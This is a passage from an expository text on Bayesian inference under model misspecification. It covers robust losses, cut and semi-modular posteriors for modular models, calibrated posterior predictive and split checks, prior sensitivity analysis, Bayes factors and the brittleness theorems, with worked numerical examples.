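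The loss also depends on the units of measurement, as absolute error does. Converting metres to centimetres multiplies the loss by 100^(−β), so with β = 0.5 the data count for a tenth as much. If the ten readings were in metres, converting them to centimetres would leave the posterior close to the prior.

Fujisawa and colleagues solve this by scaling the loss as if the data had been standardised. But outliers inflate the standard deviation. If 20% of the readings are shifted by 6, it rises from 1 to 2.6, and with β = 0.5 the data count for 60% more than without the outliers. They note that one could use a more robust measure of spread. Standardising doesn't make the intervals accurate either. If the data really follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the 95% interval for the mean with β = 0.5 contains the true mean 99.8% of the time. A learning rate or the sandwich covariance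 can correct this, but requires another estimate.

None of this stops the posterior from becoming certain of a wrong model. If a coin is fair and the two candidate models put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6, the log odds between them still follow a random walk. With β = 0.5, each head in excess of the number of tails adds 0.284 nats to the log odds for the 0.6 model, instead of 0.405 under Bayes' rule. After 10,000 flips, one model has more than 99% probability in about 87% of repetitions, compared with 91% under Bayes' rule.

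### Heavier tails

An older approach keeps Bayes' rule and changes the model. Statisticians have long recommended replacing the normal distribution with a Student-t distribution, whose density falls much more slowly far from the centre. With four degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, the posterior for the ten readings peaks at about 0.05. Changing the model keeps the usual meaning of the probabilities, and the loss needs no scaling factor. Jewson reports that Philippe Gagnon and Yoshiko Hayashi found regressions in which Student-t tails were still too light to ignore outliers, which led to a model with even heavier tails.

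Knoblauch and colleagues give three reasons to prefer the β-divergence to a model with heavier tails. Heavier tails don't help much with changepoints, because they raise an outlier's density under the new regime as well as the old one, and only the ratio of the two matters. Heavier tails also let a few outliers widen the forecasts for all the other observations. And the Student-t distribution only suits symmetric, continuous data, while the β-divergence also works for counts and skewed errors. A fourth reason is that the Student-t model did little better than the normal one in the experiment with 40% contamination.

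Those wider forecasts are an advantage if the outliers are real and will recur. In the simulation with 10% outliers, a posterior that captures the main group produces forecasts close to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These forecasts put the probability of a reading above 5 at about one in 3.5 million, but one reading in 20 is that high. A Student-t model fitted to the same data gives such a reading a probability thousands of times higher.

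## Can one faulty part of a model be kept from distorting the rest?

Robust losses discount individual readings that look improbable, but they do little when a whole data set is slightly off, because each reading in it looks ordinary. If analysts know which data set is suspect, they can let it inform some parameters and not others.

One faulty part can be kept from distorting the rest in many models because they consist of smaller models, called modules, that share a parameter. A study of air pollution might have one module that estimates pollution levels from monitoring stations and another that relates those levels to people's health. Bayes' rule updates all the parameters together, so the health records also change the estimated pollution levels. The health records add useful information if both modules are right, but if the health module is wrong, its errors spread to the pollution estimates.

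### A thousand biased readings

*Better together?* (Jacob, Murray and colleagues, 2017) studies an example from Liu, Bayarri and Berger (2009). Suppose one instrument gives 100 unbiased readings of a quantity φ, whose true value is 0, and another gives 1,000 readings that are 1 too high on average. All the readings have a standard deviation of 1. The trusted module assumes that the unbiased readings centre on φ, and the suspect module assumes that the others centre on φ + θ, where θ is the unknown bias. The analyst expects the bias to be small, so gives θ a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1.

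Suppose the two averages are exactly 0 and 1, and the prior for φ is flat. As an estimate of φ, the average of the accurate readings has a variance of 1/100, or 0.01. The other average has a variance of 1/1,000 from sampling plus 0.1² for the possible bias, or 0.011 in total. The posterior mean weights each average by the inverse of its variance:

(100 × 0 + 90.9 × 1) ÷ 190.9 = 0.476

The 95% credible intervals for φ and the bias both run from 0.33 to 0.62. The true φ is 6.6 posterior standard deviations from the posterior mean, and the true bias is 1.

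The influence of a wrong prior usually fades as data accumulate, but adding biased readings doesn't help here. They determine the sum φ + θ more and more precisely, but not how it divides between the two, and the posterior mean of φ approaches 0.5. Adding accurate readings does help, and with 10,000 of them the posterior mean would be about 0.009.

### Cutting the feedback

Let Z be the trusted module's data and Y the suspect module's data. The ordinary posterior, which this literature calls the full posterior, is

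p(φ, θ | Z, Y) = p(φ | Z, Y) × p(θ | φ, Y)

and its first factor is

p(φ | Z, Y) ∝ p(φ | Z) × p(Y | φ)

The term p(Y | φ), which statisticians call the feedback, is the likelihood of the suspect data averaged over the prior for θ. In the example, the feedback favours φ = 0.476 over φ = 0 by about 33 nats, while the accurate readings favour φ = 0 by only 11 nats.

The cut posterior leaves the feedback out:

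p_cut(φ, θ) = p(φ | Z) × p(θ | φ, Y)

The analyst learns φ from the trusted data alone, then learns θ from the suspect data for each plausible value of φ. In the example, the estimate of φ stays at 0, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.20. The estimated bias is 0.91, and its interval, from 0.72 to 1.10, contains the true value.

A simpler method is to estimate φ from the trusted data and then treat the estimate as exact. This gives an interval of 0.85 to 0.97 for the bias, which misses the true value because the method ignores the uncertainty about φ.

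Plummer (2015), in *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models*, points out that the cut posterior is a valid probability distribution but not a true posterior. According to the model, Y is evidence about both φ and θ, and the cut posterior uses it only for θ. It still fits into the framework of generalised posteriors, as Carmona and Nicholls (2020), in *Semi-Modular Inference*, prove. The loss is

−ln p(Z | φ) − ln p(Y | φ, θ) + ln p(Y | φ)

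where the last term cancels the feedback. They also prove that this kind of updating is order-coherent, provided that each batch of data enters through the right loss.

### Why ordinary sampling gives the wrong answer

Programs usually sample from a posterior in many steps, each changing a few parameters while holding the others fixed. The "cut" function in WinBUGS and OpenBUGS ignores the suspect module whenever the program changes φ. Plummer showed that this procedure doesn't generally sample from the cut posterior.

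The trouble is that when φ jumps to a new value, θ is still at a value that suited the old one, and a single step often moves it only part of the way toward values that suit the new one. In ordinary sampling, the feedback in the step for φ compensates exactly for this lag, but the cut function removes that feedback.

Suppose that, in the biased-data example, a program draws a fresh φ from the trusted module's posterior at every step. It then moves θ a tenth of the way towards its expected value given φ and adds random noise, scaled so that these moves would sample θ correctly if φ stayed fixed. Because φ changes at every step, the 95% interval for the bias is 0.84 to 0.98, when it should be 0.72 to 1.10. If θ moves half of the way each time, the interval is 0.79 to 1.03.

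Plummer ran one model in OpenBUGS with three methods of updating θ and got three different answers. For each method, two parallel runs agreed, so the usual convergence check did not detect the problem. An exact correction would require the feedback term for every value of φ, an integral that analysts can rarely calculate.

A reliable two-stage alternative is to draw many values of φ from the trusted module's posterior, run a separate sampler for θ at each value until it settles, and keep one draw from each run. Carmona and Nicholls estimate that careful use of this method takes about ten times as much computing as an ordinary analysis. Plummer also proposed moving φ to its new value in small steps and updating θ at each step. In his example, the results settled after 64 to 128 steps.

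Newer methods use approximations to reduce computation. *Enhancing Approximate Modular Bayesian Inference by Emulating the Conditional Posterior* (2024) builds a fast substitute for the posterior of θ given φ. *Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data* (2025) uses neural networks and does not need the trusted module's data, which may be confidential.

### Drugs, viruses and simulators

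Models of drugs often have one module for how the concentration in the body changes over time and another for the effect of that concentration. Pharmacologists generally understand the concentration better than the effect, so Bennett and Wakefield fitted the concentration module separately in 2001. Plummer notes that analysing the modules in sequence can be faster and more robust. Lunn and colleagues compared four versions with different cuts in 2009 and interpreted them as different degrees of confidence in the concentration module relative to the effect module.

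Plummer's example concerns human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. Surveys in 13 countries estimated how many women carried high-risk types of the virus, and cancer registries counted cases in the same populations. The suspect module assumes that the logarithm of the cancer rate rises linearly with the share of women infected, a relationship that Plummer calls speculative. The full posterior can improve the fit of the line by changing the estimated infection rates, although the surveys are the direct evidence for those rates. The full and cut posteriors for the slope hardly overlapped.

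In the cut posterior, almost all of the uncertainty about the slope came from uncertainty about the infection rates, so treating the survey estimates as exact would make the slope look far more certain than it is.

Jacob and colleagues scored forecasts for both kinds of data in this study. The posterior based on the surveys alone predicted the survey results about 10 nats better than the full posterior did. But the full posterior predicted the cancer counts about 109 nats better than the cut posterior, so the better choice depends on what the analyst wants to know.

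In another simulation of 1,000 people, the treatment had no effect. The trusted module estimated each person's chance of receiving the treatment from six characteristics, and the suspect module compared outcomes among people with similar chances. In a randomised trial, outcomes cannot affect who gets the treatment, which is a reason not to use them to estimate those chances. The cut posterior for the effect was centred near zero, while the full posterior was shifted towards a negative effect.

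Liu, Bayarri and Berger were mainly interested in computer models. Engineers often run a slow simulator at a limited number of settings, fit a fast approximation to the results, and then use real measurements to tune the simulator's inputs. If the simulator is imperfect, a joint analysis can distort the approximation to make it agree with the measurements, even though only the runs show what the simulator does. *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) lists the other reasons Liu and colleagues gave for cutting feedback: parameters that the data cannot separate, modules that different teams develop, and heavy computation.

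### When cutting gives better estimates

Cutting discards evidence, which is a mistake if the suspect module is nearly right. In the biased-data example, the cut posterior's estimate of φ has an expected squared error of 0.01, whatever the bias. The full posterior's is about 0.003 + 0.227b², where b is the true bias. With a bias of 0.1, this is 0.0052, about half the cut posterior's error. The full posterior is more accurate only if the bias is below about 0.18.

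*Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (Frazier and Nott, 2023) studies this trade-off between bias and variance in general. If the trusted module is right and the suspect module's likelihood is badly wrong, the cut posterior concentrates on the true value of the shared parameter, while the full posterior's probability near that value typically goes to zero. If the error is too small for tests to detect reliably, the cut posterior has less bias but more variance than the full posterior.

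Jacob and colleagues first pick the distribution for φ that best forecasts the trusted data, adding observations one at a time, and then consider only joint distributions that keep it. In their version of the biased-data example, the trusted module alone forecast the accurate readings about 20 nats better than the full posterior. Even the prior forecast them better than the full posterior.

The full posterior forecast the biased readings about 20 nats better than the cut posterior, but the selection rule still chooses the cut posterior because φ is meant to be the centre of the accurate readings. Someone who only wants to forecast the biased instrument would do better to ignore the accurate readings, since doing so gave the best score.

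The cut posterior's intervals can still be too narrow. *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap* (Pompe, Kasprzak and Jacob, 2021) proves a Bernstein–von Mises theorem for the cut posterior. If the trusted module is right, intervals for φ have correct coverage in large samples. Intervals for θ may not, either because the suspect module is still wrong or because the same people supply both data sets and their errors are correlated.

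In 1,000 simulated data sets with both problems, the cut posterior's 95% intervals had coverage of 95% for φ, 90% for θ and 84% for φ + θ. A version of the Bayesian bootstrap had coverage of 94% or 95% for all three. For each set of random weights, it finds the best φ for the trusted module, then the best θ given that φ and the same weights. The target for θ is its pseudo-true value given the right φ, so good coverage for θ is useful only if that value is worth knowing.

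### Cutting only part of the feedback

Carmona and Nicholls proposed semi-modular inference, which keeps some of the feedback. To learn φ, they raise the suspect module's likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1, called the learning rate, and leave the trusted module at full weight. They then learn θ again for each value of φ, with the suspect data at full weight. Setting w = 0 gives the cut posterior, and setting w = 1 gives the full posterior. The table shows the results for the biased-data example.

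| w | Posterior mean of φ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | −0.10 to 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

Halving the weight of the biased readings makes little difference here, because the equivalent of 500 readings is still plenty of data and the prior still strongly favors a small bias.

Carmona and Nicholls choose w by how well the resulting posterior forecasts new data. They simulated 1,000 smaller data sets with a bias of 1, and in 36% of them the best w was strictly between 0 and 1. The resulting estimate of φ was closer to the truth than the cut posterior's in 46% of the data sets, further from it in 0.2%, and the same in the rest. The simulations could be scored against a known truth, but with real data analysts have to estimate the forecast scores, for example by cross-validation.

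The choice of w can matter a lot. Carmona and Nicholls reanalysed data on farming around the first cities of Mesopotamia. Archaeologists wanted to know whether larger settlements manured their fields less, but about half of the manure levels were missing, and a suspect module helped to fill them in. The odds in favour of the hypothesis were 5.5 to 1 with the cut posterior and 117 to 1 with w = 0.82, the value with the best estimated forecasts. Carmona and Nicholls attribute the cut posterior's weaker result to noise in the filled-in values, which pulls the estimated effect towards zero. But good forecasts don't show that odds of 117 to 1 are justified.

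Frazier and Nott designed a semi-modular posterior that, under general conditions, has a lower large-sample risk than the cut posterior. This makes the cut posterior's point estimates inadmissible, meaning that another method is never worse and sometimes better. Classical results of this kind, which go back to Charles Stein in the 1950s, require at least three parameters. For a single mean, as in the biased-data example, no estimator has a smaller expected squared error than the average of the accurate readings for every possible bias.

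Researchers have since applied partial cuts to quite different problems. *Simultaneous Reconstruction of Spatial Frequency Fields and Sample Locations* (2024) analyses texts for a linguistic atlas, some of which have unknown origins. It limits how much those texts influence the estimated dialect map, using a loss function that reflects the purpose of the analysis to set the amount of influence. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) extends partial cuts to copula models, which describe each variable separately from the dependence between them.

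Sometimes a partial cut is not available. *Fast Approximate Modular Inference for Option Price Prediction* (2024) considers cutting the feedback from option prices to the parameters of a model of the underlying asset, and concludes that this makes the estimates more robust but discards a substantial amount of information.

### Knowing which part to distrust

All of these methods need someone to say which module is suspect. Suppose the readings are the same as before, 100 centred on 0 and 1,000 centred on 1, but the true value is 1 and the supposedly accurate instrument reads 1 too low. The cut posterior still gives an interval from −0.20 to 0.20, and more readings from the faulty instrument would narrow it around 0. A model check could show that the two sets of readings conflict, but the readings alone don't show which instrument is at fault.

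The reasons for trusting a module must therefore come from elsewhere, such as the physiology of drug absorption or the fact that treatment comes before its outcome. Deciding which modules to trust gets harder in models with more of them. *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (2022) gives a systematic way to define cuts in such models, but the analyst still decides which modules to distrust. The review *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (2023) lists defining the modules and deciding whether to cut among the method's main challenges.

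An analyst who knows what kind of error to expect may not need a cut. If the prior for the bias had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1, the full posterior would put φ at 0.01, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.20. This is almost the same as the cut posterior, and it follows from Bayes' rule. Cutting is more useful when the analyst distrusts a module but cannot describe what is wrong with it. Another option, suggested in *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* (2022), is to replace the suspect module's log-likelihood with a different loss and then check whether the cut and full posteriors still disagree.

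## Can model checks and changes of prior reveal the problem?

A cut or a robust loss helps an analyst who already suspects a faulty module or an outlier. Two older tools can give an analyst reason to suspect a problem. A model check compares the real data with data the fitted model would produce. A sensitivity analysis varies the assumptions, usually the prior, to see whether the conclusions change.

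### Comparing the data with simulated data

The most widely used check is the posterior predictive check:

1. Draw a parameter value from the posterior.
2. Simulate a data set of the same size as the real one from the model with that value.
3. Calculate a chosen statistic, such as the largest reading, for both data sets.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the simulated statistic is at least as large as the real one.

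The share in the last step is the posterior predictive p-value. If it is close to 0 or 1, the fitted model rarely produces data that resemble the real data on that statistic.

The check recovers the information about absolute fit that Bayes' rule discards. In the earlier example, a coin lands heads in 50 of 100 flips, and the candidate probabilities of heads are 0.1 and 0.2. The posterior puts nearly all its probability on 0.2, but practically none of the simulated data sets contain 50 or more heads.

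Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, revisit a textbook example from Andrew Gelman and colleagues. The data are Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements, made in 1882, of the time light takes to travel 7,442 metres. Two of them are far below the rest, and a check using the smallest value shows that a normal model does not fit. Gelman and colleagues then test whether the middle of the distribution is asymmetric by comparing how far the sixth-smallest and sixth-largest measurements lie from the mean. The p-value was 0.26 (0.208 with more simulations), and they concluded that chance could easily explain the asymmetry. Hjort and his co-authors dispute this because a posterior predictive p-value of 0.2 can be more surprising than it looks.

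### Using the data twice

Suppose a model assumes normal readings with a known standard deviation σ, and the prior for the mean is flat. After n readings with average ȳ, the posterior for the mean is normal, centred on ȳ, with variance σ²/n. If we draw a mean from this posterior and simulate n new readings, their average varies around the drawn mean with the same variance. Over many repetitions, the simulated average is therefore normal, centred on ȳ, with variance 2σ²/n. Half of the simulated averages are above ȳ, so the p-value for the average is exactly 0.5, whatever the data are.

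Statisticians call this the double use of the data, because the simulations are based on the same readings they are then compared with. The effect is milder for a more ordinary statistic, such as the largest reading. If nine readings average zero and a tenth is 3, with σ = 1, the p-value for the largest reading is about 0.05. It would be about 0.02 if the tenth reading did not influence the estimated mean.

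In 1994, Xiao-Li Meng proved that the resulting false alarms have a probability of at most twice the threshold, so a threshold of 0.05 gives at most 10%. Suppose the prior and the model are both right, so that the parameter really comes from the prior and the data from the model. If the parameter were known, the p-value would be uniform, meaning that it would fall below any value u between 0 and 1 with probability u. The posterior predictive p-value is the average of this uniform quantity over the posterior. Let a be the probability that this average is at most α. In the cases where it is, the uniform quantity also averages at most α. But a uniform quantity must average at least a/2 over cases with total probability a, because the lowest values it can take there are those from 0 to a. So a/2 is at most α, and a is at most 2α.

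In practice there are usually far fewer. James Robins, Aad van der Vaart and Valérie Ventura worked out the large-sample behaviour in 2000 for statistics that are approximately normal. Let r be the correlation, over repeated data sets, between the statistic and the value that the fitted model predicts for it. If the model is right, the p-value behaves as if it came from a z-score with variance

(1 − r²) ÷ (1 + r²)

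instead of 1. When r is 0, the p-value is uniform. When r is 1, it is always 0.5. For the median of normal data, r² is about 0.64, and the p-value falls below 0.05 in only about one data set in 4,000. The same tendency makes wrong models hard to catch. Hjort and colleagues mention a case in which M. J. Bayarri and James Berger found a p-value of 0.409 although the data clashed seriously with the model.

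### Checks with known error rates

Bayarri and Berger proposed in 2000 to remove the statistic's own information from the fit. Their partial predictive p-value divides the likelihood by the probability of the statistic:

partial posterior ∝ prior(θ) × f(y; θ) ÷ f(T(y); θ)

where f(y; θ) is the probability of the data and f(T(y); θ) that of the statistic. In the example with ten readings, this amounts to fitting the mean to the other nine, so it gives roughly 0.02. A related version, the conditional predictive p-value, fits the parameter only to a second summary of the data, which carries the information that the statistic lacks. In large samples, both p-values are uniform if the model is right.

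Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, point out that the partial posterior can be hard to calculate and must be recalculated for each new statistic. They also note that it equals the prior when the statistic contains all the data's information about the parameter. This happens with the average in the normal example, and if the prior is flat, there is then no proper distribution to simulate from.

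To recalibrate the posterior predictive p-value, Hjort and colleagues simulate many data sets from the prior and the model, calculate the p-value for each, and report how often it is at least as small as the p-value for the real data. This recalibrated value is uniformly distributed if the prior and the model are right. The method takes a lot of computation because every simulated data set needs its own posterior.

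They applied the method to records of European dippers, small river birds that researchers ringed and recaptured over six years. One model had separate survival and capture probabilities for each year, twelve parameters in total, and the other had a single value for each. The uncorrected p-values were 0.075 for the large model and 0.060 for the small one, so the large model looked slightly better. Recalibration changed them to 0.002 and 0.022, reversing the order. The 0.002 is rough because it comes from one of 500 simulated data sets, but the 0.022 comes from 11, so the difference is probably real.

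Newcomb's measurements gave recalibrated values of about 0.07 to 0.11 under weak priors, equivalent to between 0.5 and 5 observations. Hjort and colleagues consider this borderline evidence of asymmetry. With a prior equivalent to 50 observations, the value rose to 0.47.

This dependence on the prior means that the check can detect a conflict between the prior and the data even when the model is correct. In the normal example with prior mean 0 and prior standard deviation 1, suppose the true mean is 2.5 and the sample is large. The recalibrated p-value for the distance between the average and the mean is then about 0.012, even if the readings are normal and the estimate is accurate. If the prior is very wide, there is no such conflict, and the original p-value differs from 0.5 only through simulation noise. Moran and colleagues show that recalibration then only ranks this noise.

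They propose fitting the model to one part of the data and checking it on the rest. Suppose the readings come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the average of a thousand readings varies as much as a single reading. The averages of the two parts then usually differ by far more than they would under a normal model, so the held-out check rejects that model almost surely in a large sample. The ordinary check of the average still gives a p-value of 0.5, as always. In a regression with 50 observations and 100 predictors, a very wide prior for the coefficients led to severe overfitting. The held-out check detected it, but neither the ordinary check nor two recalibrated versions did.

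Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, independently developed the same check and calculated its power, the chance that it flags a wrong model. If the model cannot reproduce the statistic's average value, the power approaches 100% as data accumulate. Otherwise, the power may settle at a lower level. For example, if the model assumes a standard deviation of 1 but the true value is 2, a two-sided check of the average at the 5% level flags the model in 33% of data sets, however large they are. If the true value is 0.5, the check almost never flags the model.

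To raise the power, Li and Huggins divide the data into many groups, run a split check in each, and test whether the resulting p-values look uniform. They suggest about N^0.49 groups for N observations, or 91 groups for 10,000. They simulated counts with a variance above or below what a Poisson model allows, and again used the average as the statistic. The divided check's power reached 100% except when the true variance was 90% of the assumed variance, and the ordinary check never flagged the model.

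The table compares the checks for the normal model with a flat prior and an assumed standard deviation of 1. The true standard deviation is 2, and the test statistic is the average.

| Check | Extra computation | False alarms when the model is right | Share of data sets in which it flags the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive | None beyond the simulations | Usually fewer than the stated rate | 0% |
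| Partial predictive | A new posterior for each statistic | Stated rate in large samples | Not available with a flat prior |
| Recalibrated | A new posterior for each simulated data set | Stated rate if the prior is right too | Not available with a flat prior |
| Single split | One posterior from part of the data | Stated rate in large samples | 33% |
| Divided split | Many small posteriors, about as costly as one full one | Stated rate in large samples | Approaches 100% |

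*LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) notes that splitting the data leaves much less for fitting the model, which may make errors harder to detect. The result also depends on which observations the analyst holds out, and the divided check needs a large sample. In simulations by Li and Huggins, it still gave too many false alarms with 5,000 observations when 10% or 90% of each group's data was held out.

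The split also has to match the suspected error. Dividing dependent observations at random puts neighbours in both halves, so the averages of the halves differ by about as much as they would if the observations were independent. The regression that ignored clusters would pass a check of the average based on such a split. Li and Huggins recommend holding out whole clusters to test assumptions about how clusters differ, and some members of each cluster to test assumptions about individual members. For a time series, they suggest holding out the end if the purpose is to forecast far ahead.

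### Does a check need a known error rate?

Gelman has defended the uncalibrated check, including in a 2013 paper on two small examples with normal data. He treats the p-value as a posterior probability about new data. A value near 0.5 for the average therefore means that the model predicts averages well, even with a vague prior, and he sees no reason to want a check that would reject it. But the check seemed inappropriate in his second example, so he concluded that its relevance depends on the application. Because he assumes every model is false, he also cares more about how a model fails than about rejecting it at a fixed rate.

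The defence works for the location of the forecast but not for its precision. In the normal example with 100 readings, an assumed standard deviation of 1 and a true one of 2, the model's 95% forecast interval for the average of 100 new readings contains that average only 67% of the time. The p-value of 0.5 does not reveal this. But an analyst who uses the standard deviation of the readings as the statistic will see the error without any calibration, because simulated data sets have standard deviations of about 1, give or take 0.07, and the real one is about 2. For finding an overconfident posterior, the choice of statistic matters more than whether the p-value is uniformly distributed.

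A p-value does not measure how much harm an error in the model does. If someone fits a normal model with unknown mean and variance to 10,000 readings from an exponential distribution, any check of skewness will reject the model overwhelmingly, yet the 95% interval for the mean will still have about 95% coverage.

### Changing the prior

Jewson distinguishes three kinds of sensitivity analysis. The simplest is to try a few alternatives that come to mind. A global analysis defines a class of alternatives and finds the range of conclusions across it. A local analysis measures the effect of an infinitesimal change.

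A common choice for a global analysis is the contamination class, which contains every prior of the form

(1 − ε) × original prior + ε × any other distribution

Suppose 100 readings with a standard deviation of 1 have an average of 0.25, and the prior for the mean is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.05 to 0.44. With ε = 0.1, 10% of the prior can be replaced by any other distribution. The interval loses the most probability when that 10% sits just above its upper end, where the likelihood is highest among the excluded values. Its posterior probability then falls from 95% to about 80%.

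For a particular contaminating distribution q, the rate at which the posterior mean changes as ε moves away from zero is

(m_q ÷ m₀) × (posterior mean under q − posterior mean under the original prior)

where m_q and m₀ are the average likelihoods under the two priors. If q puts all its probability on a mean of exactly zero, the rate is −0.11, so moving 1% of the prior there lowers the posterior mean by about 0.001. A change of prior matters more if the new prior explains the data well and implies a different answer.

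*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021) proposes a local analysis that needs no list of alternative priors or likelihoods. It raises the prior and the likelihood separately to powers slightly above or below 1 and measures how the posterior changes. Scaling the likelihood is roughly like adding or removing observations. If the posterior is sensitive to both, the prior and the data probably conflict.

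The biased-data example from the discussion of cuts shows this pattern. In that example, 100 accurate readings average 0, 1,000 readings from a second instrument average 1, and the prior assumes that the second instrument's bias is small. Raising the prior for the bias to the power 0.8 moves the estimate of φ from 0.476 to 0.426, about 0.7 posterior standard deviations. Raising the likelihood to the power 1.25 has the same effect. These shifts are a useful warning, but they do not show whether the prior or an instrument is wrong.

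But the same analysis detects no problem in some of the worst cases. For the coin with 5,060 heads in 10,000 flips, the odds on 0.6 over 0.4 are about 10²¹ to one. Prior odds of 1,000 to one against 0.6 only reduce them to 10¹⁸ to one, and raising the likelihood to the power 0.8 leaves the probability of 0.6 indistinguishable from one. The posterior looks robust because the overconfidence comes from the list of candidates. The power-scaling paper warns that finding no sensitivity does not prove that a model is well-behaved. Analysts can also perturb the likelihood, but Jewson notes that formal analyses of this kind are rare. The parameters of different models often have different meanings, so analysts may have to compare forecasts instead of parameters.

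### Bayes factors

Comparisons between whole models depend far more on the prior than estimates do. A Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' average likelihoods, which is the number by which the data multiply the prior odds. For n normal readings with a standard deviation of 1, compare a model with no effect (a mean of exactly zero) with one in which the effect has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The Bayes factor in favour of an effect is

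exp( (z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²) ) ÷ √(1 + nτ²)

where z is the average divided by its standard error. The 100 readings that average 0.25 have z = 2.5.

| Prior standard deviation of the effect (τ) | Bayes factor | 95% interval for the effect if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 5.5 to 1 in favour of an effect | 0.03 to 0.39 |
| 1 | 2.2 to 1 in favour of an effect | 0.05 to 0.44 |
| 10 | 4.4 to 1 against an effect | 0.05 to 0.45 |

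With equal prior odds, the posterior probability of an effect is 69% if τ = 1 and 19% if τ = 10, while the interval hardly changes. The wide prior puts most of its probability on effects such as 2, 5 or 10, which the data rule out, and this lowers the average likelihood. As τ increases, the Bayes factor against an effect grows without limit. The posterior probabilities of evolutionary trees can be similarly sensitive to the prior on branch lengths.

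A sensitivity analysis is useful here because it shows that no normal prior centred on zero gives more than 5.5 to 1 in favour of an effect. Anyone who reports strong evidence for an effect from these data must therefore be using another kind of prior. But varying τ alone would not reveal a wrong likelihood, which can matter just as much. If the true standard deviation is 2, z is only 1.25, and the correct Bayes factor with τ = 1 is 2.4 to 1 against an effect.

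### Brittleness

A global analysis can also show too much sensitivity. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) prove that if the class of alternatives is broad enough, the range of posterior conclusions is as wide as possible, no matter how much data there is.

Their first theorem considers all models within a small distance of the original, in total variation or a related measure, and applies to continuous data observed precisely enough. However small the distance, one of these models gives a posterior estimate near the top of the range possible under the original prior, and another gives one near the bottom. The second theorem gives the same result, under weak conditions, for classes of priors that fix only finitely many features, such as the distribution of the first ten moments.

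The proof works by making the data improbable under all the unwanted hypotheses. Owhadi and colleagues illustrate it with a model for values between 0 and 1. Its parameter θ, which has a uniform prior, shifts most of the probability towards 0 or 1. After a single reading of 0.5, the posterior estimate of the distribution's mean is 0.5. Suppose we divide the density in a tiny interval around 0.5 by a billion for every θ below 0.999, and leave it unchanged for larger θ. This barely changes the probability of any event, because the interval is narrow. But only values of θ above 0.999 now explain the reading reasonably well, so the posterior concentrates on them and the estimated mean jumps to nearly 1. A mirror-image change would move it to nearly 0.

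One objection is that nobody could have placed the gap at 0.5 before seeing the reading, and a reading is very unlikely to fall into a gap whose position was fixed in advance. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst priors in a sensitivity analysis always depend on the data, so the objection would rule out sensitivity analysis altogether. This is a fair defence of the theorem as a statement about worst cases, but it does not show that two analysts who choose similar models in advance are likely to disagree. Owhadi and colleagues also accept that worst-case bounds are not the only measure of robustness.

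Another objection is that the altered models are unrealistic because they make the observed data so improbable. To test this, Owhadi and colleagues limit how much the probability of the data may differ between models. They estimate the chance that a value is at least 0.75, using priors under which the mean averages 0.375. Before any data, the highest possible estimate is 0.5. It cannot rise if every model must give the data the same probability, but then nothing can be learned from the data. If each probability may differ from a reference value by a factor of up to 2, the highest estimate is 0.8, and with a factor of 10 it is 0.99.

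The problem is worse if the limit applies to each reading separately. With a factor of γ per reading and n readings, the highest estimate is 1/(1 + γ^(−2n)). Even if γ is only 1.1, this is 0.87 after 10 readings and above 0.999 after 50. An analyst can learn from data only if the hypotheses assign them different probabilities, and small differences in the probability of each reading multiply.

The theorems depend on how one measures closeness and precision. Owhadi and colleagues note that Bayesian inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes. Suppose a bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the biased one is 0.91, and small errors in the number of coins or their fairness barely change this. Measuring closeness by KL divergence also restores a form of robustness, although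 the posterior's local sensitivity still grows without limit as data accumulate. Owhadi and colleagues suggest that coarser models may be safer when information is limited, and mention posterior predictive checks as a possible safeguard.

One kind of brittleness does not require a data-dependent construction. Owhadi and colleagues consider a prior that gives no probability to the truth or its neighbourhood, and a second prior that moves a tiny share of its probability there. Suppose a coin is fair and the candidates are 0.4 and 0.6, and we add 0.5 with a prior probability of one in a million. After 10,000 flips, the log-likelihood of 0.5 exceeds that of the better of the other two by an average of 188 nats, while its low prior reduces its log posterior odds by only 14. The two priors are almost identical, but the first posterior puts nearly all its probability on either 0.4 or 0.6, and the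 second puts nearly all of it on 0.5. A sensitivity analysis would uncover this only if its class of priors allowed some probability on 0.5.

### Errors that neither tool can find

A model can pass every check an analyst runs and still fail one that nobody thought of. Suppose the device that enters each flip twice records 100 flips of a fair coin, and the model allows any head-probability. The share of heads looks fine, and so does a random split of the entries. No reasonable change of prior matters much. Yet the 95% interval has only 83% coverage. Counting how often neighbouring entries agree would expose the error. Under the model, about 100 of the 199 neighbouring pairs should agree, with a standard deviation of 7, but about 150 do. Only someone who suspects repeated entries, or some other dependence, would think of counting them.

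Other errors cannot be detected from the data. In the earlier example, a treatment has no effect, but a missing variable makes its pseudo-true effect 0.1. If all the relationships are linear and all the variation is normal, a regression of outcome on treatment describes their joint distribution exactly, so even a calibrated check with the best statistic flags it no more often than a correct model. A sensitivity analysis can help if the analyst adds a parameter for the hidden cause and varies its prior. The data cannot determine the size of that parameter, so the result depends on what the analyst assumes.

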